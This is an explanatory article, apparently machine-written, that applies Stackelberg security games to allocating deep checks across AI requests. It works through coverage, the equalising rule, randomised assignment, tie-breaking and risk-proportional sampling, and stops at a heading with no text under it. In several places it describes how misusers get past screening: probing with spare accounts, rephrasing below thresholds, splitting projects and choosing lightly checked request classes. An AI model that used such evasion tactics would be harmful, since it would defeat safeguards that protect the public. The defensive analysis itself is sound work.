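# Stackelberg security games for allocating limited screening across AI requests

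## The problem of screening AI requests when misusers adapt

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has too few guards to protect everything and an attacker who studies how the defender uses those guards, then strikes where he expects to gain the most. Researchers first built such models for airports, flights and harbours. A company that offers an AI model to the public faces a similar problem. It receives a very large number of requests, nearly all of them harmless, but a few people want help with something damaging, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. The company, as the defender, can examine only a small share of the requests closely, and the misusers, as the attackers, can change how they ask once they learn what it examines.

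The defender can score every request with a small classifier, a program that reads a request and assigns it a risk score, which estimates how likely the request is to be misuse. A deep check is a careful examination of a single request by a much larger classifier or by a person. It takes far more computing time or reviewers' hours and delays the user longer, so the defender can run only a limited number a day. In the models, the defender allocates deep checks by request class, a group of requests it treats alike, such as biology questions from new accounts. The coverage of a class is the probability that a request in it receives a deep check. If a class receives 20,000 requests a day and the defender picks 1,000 of them at random for deep checks, coverage is 5%.

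With a very good classifier, the defender still has to choose which requests to check closely, because misuse is so rare that most of the classifier's alarms are false. This also applies to the cascades that providers build, in which a lightweight check runs on all requests and passes the suspicious ones to a more resource-intensive check.

### Why most alarms are false

A check's sensitivity is the share of misuse attempts it catches among those it screens. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags.

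If 20 of a day's 1,000,000 requests are misuse, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would, on average, catch 19 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 85 hours to check that day's alarms, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests from people such as students, nurses and hobbyists.

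These figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on their exact values. Raising the sensitivity to 100% adds one real alarm and does not reduce the thousand false ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% helps much more, because it leaves about 100 false alarms and makes 16% of all alarms real. Most alarms are still false because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 50,000 to 1, and no classifier changes that ratio.

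Medical screening for a rare disease has the same arithmetic, but patients don't try to get past the test. The 95% sensitivity in the example was measured on attempts collected earlier. If attackers learn which phrasings score high and rewrite their questions, the sensitivity on the new attempts might be 50%. The defender would then catch 10 of the 20 attempts and still get the thousand false alarms. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, raise this objection to filters that remove poisoned examples from training data. They argue that developers who treat the task as sorting a fixed set of items in effect encourage adversaries to design inputs that fall just below the detection threshold.

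### The order of moves

Ticket inspection on public transport poses the same problem. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues describe networks without turnstiles, where the law requires passengers to buy a ticket but they can board without one. Patrols move around the system, inspect tickets and fine the evaders they find.

Suppose one patrol has to cover two train lines that are equally useful to fare evaders. If it works line A every day, evaders notice and take line B. The patrol may still inspect thousands of tickets on line A, but it does nothing to stop evaders who know its routine. If it instead chooses a line by coin toss each morning, an evader has a 50% chance of meeting the patrol on either line, even if he knows about the coin toss, as long as he doesn't know that day's result.

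Passengers in Berlin use an app called FreiFahren to report ticket inspectors, whose positions then appear on a map of the network. In an interview with the Berlin daily taz, *„Mich hat dieses Kontrollregime emotional sehr aufgebracht“* (2026), co-founder Johan Trieloff put the number of regular users at about 40,000. He said that the app also uses typical patterns to forecast which way a team will move next, and that some inspectors always ride back and forth over the same stretch of line. Such forecasts work only to the extent that the teams move predictably.

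It is unclear how much the app helps evaders. The transit operator BVG criticised it as lacking solidarity but saw no sign so far that inspectors were catching fewer people, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *BVG kritisiert «FreiFahren»-App als unsolidarisch* (2026). That is weak evidence either way. Many of the app's users have a ticket and report inspectors on principle, and Trieloff said that some who can afford a ticket buy one when the app warns them.

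In a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and commits to a level of coverage for every class. The attacker observes the coverage, but not which individual requests the defender will screen, and then chooses where to make his attempt. He chooses a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given the defender's strategy. For example, if the same harmful question could pass as a biology question from a new account or a chemistry question from an old one, he compares the two classes by what success would bring and how likely he is to get through.

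The harm value of a class is the damage done if an attempt in that class succeeds, and in the basic model the attacker gains exactly that amount. Worst-case harm is the expected harm when the attacker picks his best option under the announced coverage. The defender can foresee this choice, so it commits to the coverage that minimizes worst-case harm. That commitment, given that the attacker observes it and best-responds, is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

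A screening policy that would have caught most of last month's misuse can still be a poor one, because next month's attackers will switch to the class of requests it screens lightly.

Real attackers will rarely know the coverage exactly, since a provider has no need to publish it. They can learn something about it by sending test requests from spare accounts and noting which ones lead to a refusal, a delay or a ban. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, defend the assumption of exact knowledge as deliberately pessimistic, for cases where nobody can tell what the adversary knows. Kim and colleagues make the same argument for AI, since a policy that still works when part of it leaks will probably work in milder conditions too.

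In the basic model, the defender also loses little through this caution. When one side's gain is the other side's loss, the best commitment is the strategy the defender would choose if both sides moved at once, as De Nittis and Trovò (2018) note in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*. Keeping the probabilities secret would therefore gain the defender nothing against an attacker who can work out the defender's reasoning.

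### Where the idea comes from

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the leader-follower model in a 1934 book about market structure. Antoine Augustin Cournot had described rival firms that choose their output at the same time, whereas Stackelberg let one firm choose first and the other react.

Inspection games originated separately, in the arms control and disarmament problems of the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys their history. In these games, an inspector with a limited number of visits checks whether another party is keeping an agreement it would like to break. In an early version by Melvin Dresher, the inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count the visits as they happen.

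The smallest case of Dresher's game has two periods and one inspection visit. A successful violation gives the violator 1 and the inspector −1, and these payoffs reverse if the inspector catches him. If the inspector tosses a fair coin to decide when to visit, the violator can gain 1/2 on average by waiting. He cheats in the second period if the visit came in the first, and otherwise stays honest.

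The inspector does better to visit in the first period with probability 1/3, which follows from the general formula in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). Cheating at once then succeeds with probability 2/3 and fails with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3, the same as waiting. The inspector holds the visit back more often than not because, once it has been made, the other party knows it can cheat safely.

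In that game the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. In many real inspections they are not, because both sides would prefer compliance to a caught violation, which for the inspector still means that the agreement has failed. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) studies the case where the inspector can announce a randomised strategy in advance, while the other player, who has promised to comply, cannot openly threaten to break his word. Announcing the strategy helps the inspector. An example with invented payoffs, which satisfies von Stengel's conditions, shows how much this can help. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

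| | Other party complies | Other party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If the inspector visits with probability 10%, the other party's expected payoff from violating is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as from complying. When both sides decide simultaneously, the equilibrium has the inspector visiting 10% of the time and the other party violating 20% of the time, and the inspector loses 2 on average. Some violations must remain, because an inspector who expected none would not visit, and the other party knows it. If the inspector can instead publicly commit to visiting slightly more than 10% of the time, the other party's best response is always to comply. The inspector's average loss then falls to about 0.1, all of it from the visits. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the commitment, since he visits hardly more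 often than before.

Security games grew out of this work in the mid-2000s. By then Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir had analysed commitment to randomised strategies in general. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied how hard it is to compute the best commitment. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends that research. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), begins its account of applications in 2006 with the problem of dividing security resources among the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. The US Coast Guard was among the later users.

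The security game most similar to request screening is a later variant for airport passengers, which Perrault and colleagues describe. An adversary poses as an ordinary passenger and chooses when to arrive so as to lower the chance of detection. The screeners know each passenger's risk category and have several kinds of equipment that work at different speeds.

The application of security games to AI is recent and mostly theoretical. Kim and colleagues propose using them to audit the human feedback that developers use in training, to assign reviewers to test a model before release, and to decide which of several models should handle which task. They report no experiments. Their third proposal is the closest to request screening. Its targets are tasks, and an attack may be an adversarial prompt aimed at a task that the provider has given to a less capable model. However, it allocates limited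 model capacity rather than limited deep checks, so it applies to request screening only by analogy.

### What the basic model leaves out

In its simplest form, the game has one attacker who makes one attempt. A deep check always detects misuse and never flags an innocent user. The attacker can choose any class but cannot change its coverage, and he faces no penalty beyond failure if the defender stops him. The defender knows the harm value of every class, and the attacker knows the coverage and always picks his best option.

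None of this holds exactly for a real AI service. Large classifiers and human reviewers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. An attacker can disguise a request or an account so that the defender places it in a less closely checked class, and the defender's risk scores may be wrong even without any disguise. An attacker can also split one harmful project into many innocent-looking requests. Providers can close accounts, and a person who expects that may give up or switch to another model.

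The older applications had similar problems. De Nittis and Trovò explain that the one-shot game was not enough for protecting wildlife because poachers attack repeatedly, spend less time and effort on each attack, and generally do not carry out extensive surveillance beforehand. Their limited knowledge and imperfect choices therefore matter more. But frequent attacks also give the defender data about how attackers choose. Sinha and colleagues list extensions of the model for many of these cases. In some, the attacker picks targets at random but is less likely to pick well-guarded ones. Others are designed to tolerate errors in the payoffs, and audit games also let the defender choose a punishment.

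An AI provider cannot list every target before the game starts, as an airport with a known number of terminals can. Kim and colleagues point out that the tasks people bring to a language model form a vast and open-ended space, in which failures can be subtle or delayed and the payoffs can shift quickly. The provider has to define the request classes itself before it can compute any coverage, and an attacker may find a kind of request that the provider did not anticipate.

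## How the optimal allocation of checks is computed

Once the provider has chosen its request classes, it needs to know how many requests arrive in each class, the harm value of each class, and how many deep checks it can run to compute the best coverage. For example, a provider might have three classes and run 20,000 deep checks a day, where a deep check never misses misuse.

| Class | Example | Requests a day | Harm value |
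|---|---|---|---|
| H | Questions about dangerous pathogens | 20,000 | 10 |
| M | Questions about breaking into networks | 80,000 | 6 |
| L | Everything else | 900,000 | 1 |

The figures are hypothetical, and the unit of harm is arbitrary because only the ratios between harm values affect the allocation. According to Perrault and colleagues, safety experts supplied the equivalent values for Los Angeles International Airport and linked them to the number of people an attack might kill. An AI provider would have to make similar judgements.

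### The game in formal terms

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, set out a compact form of the game. The defender has $m$ identical resources, such as guards, to cover a larger number of targets, and the attacker strikes one target. Each target $t$ has four payoffs. The defender gets $U_d^c(t)$ if the attacker strikes $t$ while a resource covers it and $U_d^u(t)$ if none does. The attacker gets $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$ in the same two cases. Covering the target that is struck helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and the payoffs don't depend on whether the other targets are covered.

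The defender's strategy then reduces to a coverage vector, a list of the probabilities $c_t$ that a resource covers each target. These probabilities can add up to at most $m$, because a resource covers only one target at a time. An attacker who strikes $t$ can expect

$$U_a(t, c) = c_t\,U_a^c(t) + (1 - c_t)\,U_a^u(t),$$

and the defender's expected payoff has the same form. In an example from Kiekintveld's paper, an uncovered target is worth 30 to the attacker and −20 to the defender, and a covered one −10 and 5. At 50% coverage the attacker expects 10 and the defender −7.5. At 75% the attacker expects nothing, so he would do as well to stay at home.

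The attack set contains every target that gives the attacker his highest expected payoff. When there are several, the model needs a rule for which one he picks. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, he picks the one that is best for the defender, and the defender chooses the coverage that maximizes its own payoff given that rule. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, he picks the one that is worst for the defender. Most researchers use the strong version because it always exists, whereas the weak one may not.

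Request screening fits this form if every request counts as a separate target. The provider in the example then has 1,000,000 targets and 20,000 resources. All requests in a class have the same payoffs, so the provider has no reason to favour one over another, and its whole strategy consists of three coverage probabilities, one for each class. Covering a class of $N$ requests at probability $c$ takes $N \times c$ checks. Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, model airport passengers in much the same way. In their model, the chance that a screening team detects an attacker in a passenger category is the share of that category the team handles, multiplied by the team's effectiveness.

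### The linear program and the equalising rule

Write $v_i$ for the harm value of class $i$, which in the basic screening game is also the attacker's gain. If the defender checks the attacker's request, both get zero. Let $N_i$ be the number of requests in the class, $x_i$ the number of checks it receives, and $B$ the total number of checks. The defender solves

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & z\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{N_i}\right) \le z \quad\text{for every class } i,\\ & \sum_i x_i \le B,\qquad 0 \le x_i \le N_i.\end{aligned}$$

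The first constraint keeps the attacker's expected gain in every class at or below $z$, so the smallest possible $z$ is the lowest worst-case harm the defender can achieve. The problem is a linear program, meaning that its goal and constraints are linear in the unknowns, and standard software solves very large linear programs quickly.

The solution has a simple form. Suppose a class receives checks but leaves the attacker less than $z$. The defender could take a few checks away from it without making it the attacker's favourite and spend them on the classes where he does get $z$, which would lower $z$. So in the best allocation, every class that receives checks leaves the attacker exactly $z$. Setting $v_i(1 - c_i) = z$ gives the equalising rule:

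$$c_i = 1 - \frac{z}{v_i}\quad\text{if } v_i > z,\qquad c_i = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A class worth less than $z$ gets no checks because the attacker would avoid it even if the defender never looked there.

Only $z$ is still unknown, and the budget fixes it. If H and M get checks and L does not, the checks add up to

$$20{,}000\left(1 - \frac{z}{10}\right) + 80{,}000\left(1 - \frac{z}{6}\right) = 20{,}000,$$

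which gives $z = 5.22$. This lies below 6 and above 1, so the assumption about which classes get checks was right. Coverage is 47.8% for H, 13.0% for M and zero for L. In numbers of checks, that is about 9,565 for H and 10,435 for M.

With hundreds of classes, it is easier to find the right set by starting with the class most attractive to the attacker and adding others in order of attractiveness. Kiekintveld's group do this with an algorithm called ORIGAMI. In the example, the defender first adds checks to H until it is no more attractive than M. That takes 8,000 checks (40% coverage) and leaves 12,000. Making both classes no more attractive than L would take another 76,667 checks, so the defender stops adding classes. It then divides the 12,000 so that H and M stay equally attractive, with about 1,565 going to H and 10,435 to M.

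A calculation from the attacker's side confirms that no allocation does better. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, pairs the defender's linear program with one for the attacker, and both have the same optimal value. In the example, the attacker's solution is to choose H 13% of the time and M 87% of the time. Without any checks, the expected harm would be 0.13 × 10 + 0.87 × 6, or about 6.52. Each check in H prevents 0.13 × 10 / 20,000 of that harm on average, each check in M prevents the same amount (0.87 × 6 / 80,000), and a check in L prevents nothing. So 20,000 checks prevent at most 1.30 of the harm however the defender distributes them, and at least 5.22 remains.

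### Comparison with simpler rules

Without a security-game model, a provider might check the same share of every class of requests, check classes in proportion to their harm, or concentrate checks on the most harmful class. The table compares these rules when the attacker knows the coverage and picks the class that is best for him.

| Rule | Coverage of H | Coverage of M | Coverage of L | Attacker's best class | Worst-case harm |
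|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform checking | 2% | 2% | 2% | H | 9.80 |
| Coverage in proportion to harm value | 12.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% | H | 8.73 |
| All checks on H | 100% | 0% | 0% | M | 6.00 |
| Equalising rule | 47.8% | 13.0% | 0% | H or M | 5.22 |

Uniform checking hardly reduces worst-case harm below 10, its level with no checking, because it uses 18,000 of the 20,000 checks on L, a class the attacker would never choose. Coverage in proportion to harm value still uses 11,392 checks on L, more than on the other two classes together, because L is so large.

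Putting every check on H does much better, but uses more checks there than needed. The attacker already loses interest in H at 40% coverage, so the other 12,000 checks don't affect his best option, which is M at full value.

How much the optimal allocation improves on uniform checking depends heavily on the numbers used. In the example, the equalising rule cuts worst-case harm by 47%. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) presents general software for problems where one party plans around another's best response. It includes a small, randomly generated security game in which optimised coverage cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage, but a single random game indicates little about how much a real service would gain. If all classes had the same harm value, uniform checking would already be optimal.

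### Budget and volume

Doubling the budget to 40,000 checks lowers $z$ to 3.91, with coverage of 60.9% for H and 34.8% for M. Worst-case harm falls by only a quarter because the extra checks are split between the two classes.

Additional checks reduce worst-case harm by less each time the defender has to cover another class. The first 8,000 checks all go to H and lower worst-case harm from 10 to 6, or by 0.5 per thousand checks. Beyond that point, the defender must also cover M, and each thousand checks lowers the harm by only 0.065. L starts to receive checks when the budget passes about 84,700, and the reduction then falls to roughly 0.001 per thousand checks.

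These rates depend on both volume and harm. Under the equalising rule, a class receives $N_i(1 - z/v_i)$ checks, so lowering the attacker's payoff there by one unit requires $N_i/v_i$ more checks. That is 2,000 for H, 13,333 for M and 900,000 for L. Although M is less harmful than H, it receives more checks because it has four times as many requests.

Suppose the volumes of H and M were swapped, with 80,000 requests in H and 20,000 in M. The harm values and total traffic are unchanged, but worst-case harm rises to 7.5. All 20,000 checks now go to H, where they cover only 25% of requests. M gets none because an attacker prefers a 75% chance of causing harm of 10 in H to a certain harm of 6 in M.

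A rule of thumb that ignores volume can come close to the optimum by chance. If the provider divides its checks among H, M and L in the ratio 10:6:1, worst-case harm is 5.47 in the original example, which is close to the optimum, but 8.53 with the volumes swapped.

Growth in harmless traffic also weakens the defence. If the number of requests in M doubles to 160,000 because more security students sign up, and the budget stays at 20,000, worst-case harm rises from 5.22 to 5.58 with no new attackers. If traffic doubles in every class, the provider needs twice as many checks to keep worst-case harm the same.

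### Why the checks have to be random

As with the ticket patrols, coverage protects a class only if the attacker cannot predict which requests the defender will check. In the example, an attacker who can predict the checks gets 10 from a single unchecked request in H. The best predictable plan is therefore to check all of H, which uses up the budget and leaves a worst-case harm of 6.00 from M. A random plan with the same budget reduces worst-case harm to 5.22. With 19,999 checks, the predictable plan can no longer cover all of H and its worst-case harm rises to 10, while the random plan is practically unaffected. Doubling the budget would not help the predictable plan, because 60,000 requests in M would remain unchecked and the attacker needs only one. It would need 100,000 checks to do better than 6.

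In Xu's model, the attacker plans his attack before the defender draws that day's assignment. A provider can draw later, after the request arrives, but it has to keep the draw independent of anything the attacker controls. If the provider selected requests by the last digit of the account number, for example, an attacker with several accounts could find one that the provider never checks.

### From probabilities to daily assignments

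The linear program gives only probabilities, so the provider still has to choose which requests to check each day. Kiekintveld and co-authors prove that when the checks are identical and each examines one request, the provider can always choose in a way that matches the computed probabilities.

The coverage vectors that satisfy the constraints and use the full budget form a solid with flat sides. At each corner, every coverage value is 0 or 1, so the corner is an actual assignment of checks to requests. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, and the defender uses the weights as the probabilities of drawing each assignment.

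Suppose the defender has two checks for three requests, A, B and C, with target coverage of 90%, 60% and 50%. The defender checks A and B together with probability 50%, A and C with probability 40%, and B and C with probability 10%. Each request then gets its target coverage, and both checks are always used.

The number of possible assignments grows very quickly, reaching about 1.7 × 10¹³ with 100 targets and 10 resources, so the coverage vector is a useful shortcut. Xu shows that in a zero-sum game with $n$ targets the defender never needs to mix more than $n + 1$ assignments, so 101 are enough in this example.

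An AI provider receives its requests one at a time and does not know the day's total in advance. The simplest method is to decide at random, separately for each request, whether to check it, with a probability of 47.8% in H and 13.0% in M. The daily number of checks then has a standard deviation of about 120. If 20,000 is a hard limit, the provider can aim for an average of 19,700. It would then exceed the limit on fewer than one day in a hundred, and worst-case harm would rise only to 5.24. Changes in traffic are a bigger problem. If M is 10% busier than usual, the same probabilities would result in another 1,043 checks, so the provider would have to adjust coverage during the day.

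Assignments also remain possible when resources differ in which targets they can handle, for instance if some reviewers understand only biology. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) proves this by applying the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to a table of the probabilities of assigning each resource to each target. If every row and every column adds up to at most 1, the table is a weighted average of tables containing only zeros and ones, each of which is a valid assignment.

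The guarantee can fail when one resource covers several targets together, as when an air marshal flies out on one plane and back on another. For example, suppose one guard has three targets and two permitted patrols, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3. If the guard chooses between the patrols by tossing a coin, the targets are covered 50%, 100% and 50% of the time. The guard cannot cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each and leave target 2 uncovered, even though those two probabilities add up to only 1.

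An example from Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr shows how misleading the probabilities can be. It has six targets and three resources, each of which covers one of six permitted pairs of targets. The pairs form two triangles. The three resources can never cover more than five targets at once, even though using each pair half the time makes the coverage probabilities for every target add up to 1. Covering all six would take three pairs that don't overlap, and each triangle has room for only one.

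A reviewer who reads all the requests from one account is also covering several targets together. This doesn't make the allocation harder to compute as long as the groups don't overlap, since the provider can treat each account as a single target with its own review time. The problem would become hard again if groups overlapped, for example if some reviews covered an account and others covered everyone who had sent a similar prompt.

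In such cases, computing the best strategy can be hard. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr prove that it is NP-hard when resources differ and each covers a pair of targets, even if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. This means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Xu proves that an efficient method for the whole game exists exactly when there is one for a simpler sub-problem, in which each target has a known weight and the defender looks for the single assignment that covers the most weight. When each check examines one request, the solution to the sub-problem is to pick the requests with the largest weights, so the basic screening game is easy to solve at any size.

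### When the attacker's gain differs from the harm

An attacker's gain can differ from the damage he does. A criminal may earn more from breaking into a company's network than from knowledge about pathogens, even though the provider considers the pathogen request far worse. Suppose success is worth 7 to him in H, 8 in M and 1 in L, while the harm to the defender remains 10, 6 and 1.

The method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 handles such games by solving a separate linear program for each target. In the version by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, which uses coverage probabilities, the program for a target $t^*$ is

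$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & U_d(t^*, c)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & U_a(t, c) \le U_a(t^*, c)\quad\text{for every target } t,\end{aligned}$$

together with the budget and the requirement that each probability lies between 0 and 1. It answers a hypothetical question: if the defender wants the attacker to choose $t^*$, what is the best coverage that makes this his best response? After solving all the programs, the defender adopts the solution with the highest payoff.

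In the example there are three programs, one for each class.

- For H, the best result is a loss of 8.89.
- For M, the best result is a loss of 4.67.
- For L, there is no solution, because 20,000 checks cannot make H and M less attractive than a class worth 1.

The defender therefore chooses the solution for M, which has coverage of 11.1% in H and 22.2% in M. The attacker's expected payoff is 6.22 in either class. Kiekintveld's group combine the separate programs into a single one, called ERASER, by adding a variable for each target that is 1 if the attacker chooses that target and 0 otherwise.

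The programs for H and M arrive at the same coverage. They differ only in which class the attacker is supposed to choose. This reflects a general property of these games when each resource covers one target and more coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The coverage that pushes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible is then also best for the defender, which is why ORIGAMI needs only the attacker's payoffs. The equalising rule still applies, with coverage

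$$c_t = \frac{U_a^u(t) - k}{U_a^u(t) - U_a^c(t)}$$

for each target in the attack set, where $k$ is the attacker's best expected payoff. With a payoff of zero for a checked attempt, this reduces to the earlier formula. A penalty for getting caught would make $U_a^c(t)$ negative and lower the coverage needed to reach a given $k$.

### What happens at a tie

In the original example, the attacker's gain equals the defender's harm, so it doesn't matter how he breaks a tie between H and M. The defender loses 5.22 either way. With different payoffs, it does matter. At the coverage just computed, the attacker is indifferent between M and H, but the defender loses 4.67 if he chooses M and 8.89 if he chooses H. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes he chooses M.

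The usual defence of this assumption is that the defender can break the tie itself. If it moves 100 checks from M to H, the attacker strictly prefers M, and the defender's loss rises by less than 0.01. Moving only 10 would raise the loss by a tenth as much. An even smaller shift would always break the tie too, so no strategy that avoids the tie is exactly optimal. The tie-breaking rule gives the theory a definite solution.

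A tiny shift is enough only if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs precisely. If success in H is worth 7.1 to the attacker instead of 7, he chooses H even after the shift of 100 checks, and the defender's loss nearly doubles. Moving 2,000 checks from M to H raises the expected loss only from 4.67 to 4.82, and the attacker still prefers M as long as success in H is worth less than about 8.1 to him.

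The defender can instead ignore the attacker's motives and use the coverage from the original example, 47.8% for H and 13.0% for M. The defender then loses at most 5.22 whatever the attacker wants, so this seems the better choice for a provider that knows little about who is misusing its model.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that this fragility is typical of leader-follower games. They call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. In zero-sum games, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable. When both sides' payoffs are drawn at random, however, the leader's best commitment is almost always either a fixed action or an unstable randomised strategy. The theorem does not strictly cover security games, because their payoffs follow a pattern that random draws would almost never produce, but its conclusion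 still holds for many of them. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, note that ties are the normal outcome in security games, since an efficient allocation puts neither too much nor too little coverage on any target.

Guo's group also show that the defender may be unable to break the tie when there are restrictions on how it can use its resources. In their example, a single guard protects four targets and can follow only certain patrols. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's expected loss is 1/3, provided that the attacker chooses one particular target. But every small change in the patrol probabilities makes some other target more attractive to him, and the lowest loss the defender can bring about near that equilibrium is 2/3. With a quite different mixture of patrols, the defender can bring its loss as close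 to 1/2 as it likes. They propose searching for the strategy with the best result that the defender can bring about, and show that this takes little more computation than finding the ordinary equilibrium.

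## Checking requests in proportion to their estimated risk

The simplest alternative to a game is for the defender to rank requests by estimated risk and check the riskiest ones most. This can go wrong even when the estimates are accurate, because "risk" can mean either how often misuse occurred in a class of requests in the past or how much an attacker could gain there now. The equalising rule uses the attacker's potential gain, whereas a provider's records show the frequency of misuse, which changes when the screening policy changes.

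Suppose the provider in the running example spent last month's whole budget on H, the pathogen questions. Attackers who knew this asked in M instead, and a later review of the logs finds all of the month's misuse there. If the provider now moves its 20,000 checks to M, it covers 25% of that class and none of H. An attacker can then get 10 from H, compared with at most 6 under the old policy. The new policy is therefore worse than the old one, even though it is based on a correct estimate of last month's risk.

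### Past misuse rates as a guide

The misuse a defender records also depends on where it checks. Suppose two classes each receive 10,000 requests a day, including 10 that are misuse. If a provider deep-checks 30% of requests in the first class and 10% in the second, it will find on average three cases a day in the first and one in the second. If it compared these counts, it might move all its checks to the first class. It would then find four cases a day there and none in the second, which would seem to confirm its choice. William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, describes this feedback loop in UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010). Officers who breathalyse drivers named Patrick more often than others will find more drunk Patricks, and may then test Patricks even more.

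Dividing the number of cases by the number of checks removes this error, since both classes then show one case per thousand checks. But the result is the misuse rate only at the coverage used at the time. In *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, Manski (2005) asks what a planner can conclude from such data when he knows that more searching never increases offending, but not how much it reduces offending. Suppose the police searched 20% of a group and 10% of its members committed an offence. The planner can conclude that at least 10% would offend at any lower search rate, and at most 10% at any higher rate.

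Even this rules out some policies. If a search costs less than the harm it prevents at the observed offence rate, every search rate below the past one is a mistake, whatever the size of the deterrent effect. How far to go above the past rate depends on the planner's attitude to uncertainty. One criterion Manski considers is minimax regret, which picks the rate that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. If a completed offence does harm of 100, a search costs 5 and punishing an offender costs nothing, his formula gives a search rate of 73% for the group above.

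### The square-root rule

Even when the probabilities are accurate and don't change in response to the policy, checking people in proportion to their risk gains nothing over checking them uniformly at random, as Press (2009) proved in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*.

There are $N$ people, exactly one of whom is a wrongdoer, and person $i$ is the wrongdoer with probability $p_i$. The defender draws one person at a time for a check, picking person $i$ with probability $q_i$. It keeps no record of the people it has cleared, so it may check the same person again, as happens at airport checkpoints. If the wrongdoer is person $i$, each draw finds him with probability $q_i$, which takes $1/q_i$ draws on average. The expected number of checks is therefore

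$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Uniform sampling sets every $q_i$ to $1/N$, which makes the sum $N$. Sampling in proportion to risk sets $q_i = p_i$, so every term equals 1 and the sum is again $N$.

The best rule lies between the two. *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, a blog post about Press's result, derives it as follows. A small increase in $q_i$ lowers the expected number of checks at a rate of $p_i/q_i^2$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for everyone, or the defender could reduce the expected number of checks by shifting some sampling from one person to another. So $q_i$ has to be proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, and the expected number of checks falls to $\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\right)^2$. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist, who would get three times as many checks.

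Take six people, one with probability 0.5 and five with probability 0.1 each.

| Rule | Chance of drawing the high-risk person | Chance of drawing each other person | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.7% | 16.7% | 6 |
| Proportional to risk | 50% | 10% | 6 |
| Square root of risk | 30.9% | 13.8% | 5.24 |

Under the proportional rule, the defender needs an average of two checks if the high-risk person is guilty. If he is innocent, it needs an average of ten, because it keeps rechecking someone it has already found innocent. The square-root rule raises the first average to 3.24 and lowers the second to 7.24.

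A defender that remembers whom it has checked can do much better by checking each person once, from most to least risky. In the example, this takes 2.5 checks on average. Press uses this sorted search as his benchmark and finds that the square-root rule usually needs only a modest multiple of that number of checks, such as twice as many when everyone is equally likely to be guilty. An AI provider can get some of this advantage by logging the accounts it has reviewed. A clean review can become outdated, however, because an account that has asked only harmless questions may later ask harmful ones.

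Press also covers checks that sometimes miss. The best sampling probability is then proportional to $\sqrt{p_i/d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the chance that a check on person $i$ recognises him if he is guilty. If deep checks catch a quarter of misuse in one class and all of it in an equally risky class, the defender should sample the first class twice as often. Press concedes that checking more often where checks are less effective may seem counter-intuitive.

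The result also depends on measuring success by the number of checks needed to find the wrongdoer. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that a terrorist with a bomb needs to get through only once, so airports should minimise the probability that he gets through on his first attempt. The best rule is then to check the riskiest people until the budget runs out. Meng's example has 880 passengers and enough staff to check 220. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The terrorist escapes with probability 75% under uniform sampling, 33.75% under the square-root rule, and 15% if the staff check the 220 riskiest passengers.

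Meng also considers a defender who searches the whole population repeatedly, so that a wrongdoer escapes only if every round misses him. As the number of rounds grows, the best sampling approaches uniform, and the square-root rule becomes worse than uniform sampling. In his example, the square-root rule checks the 640 low-risk passengers half as often as uniform sampling does, so after many rounds they account for most of the remaining chance of escape.

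Even with fixed probabilities, the best rule depends on the kind of harm. Meng's criterion is a better fit for a request that does its damage once, such as a question whose answer completes a recipe for a pathogen. Press's criterion fits an account that writes scam messages every day, because the damage grows until the provider finds the account.

### When the wrongdoer can choose

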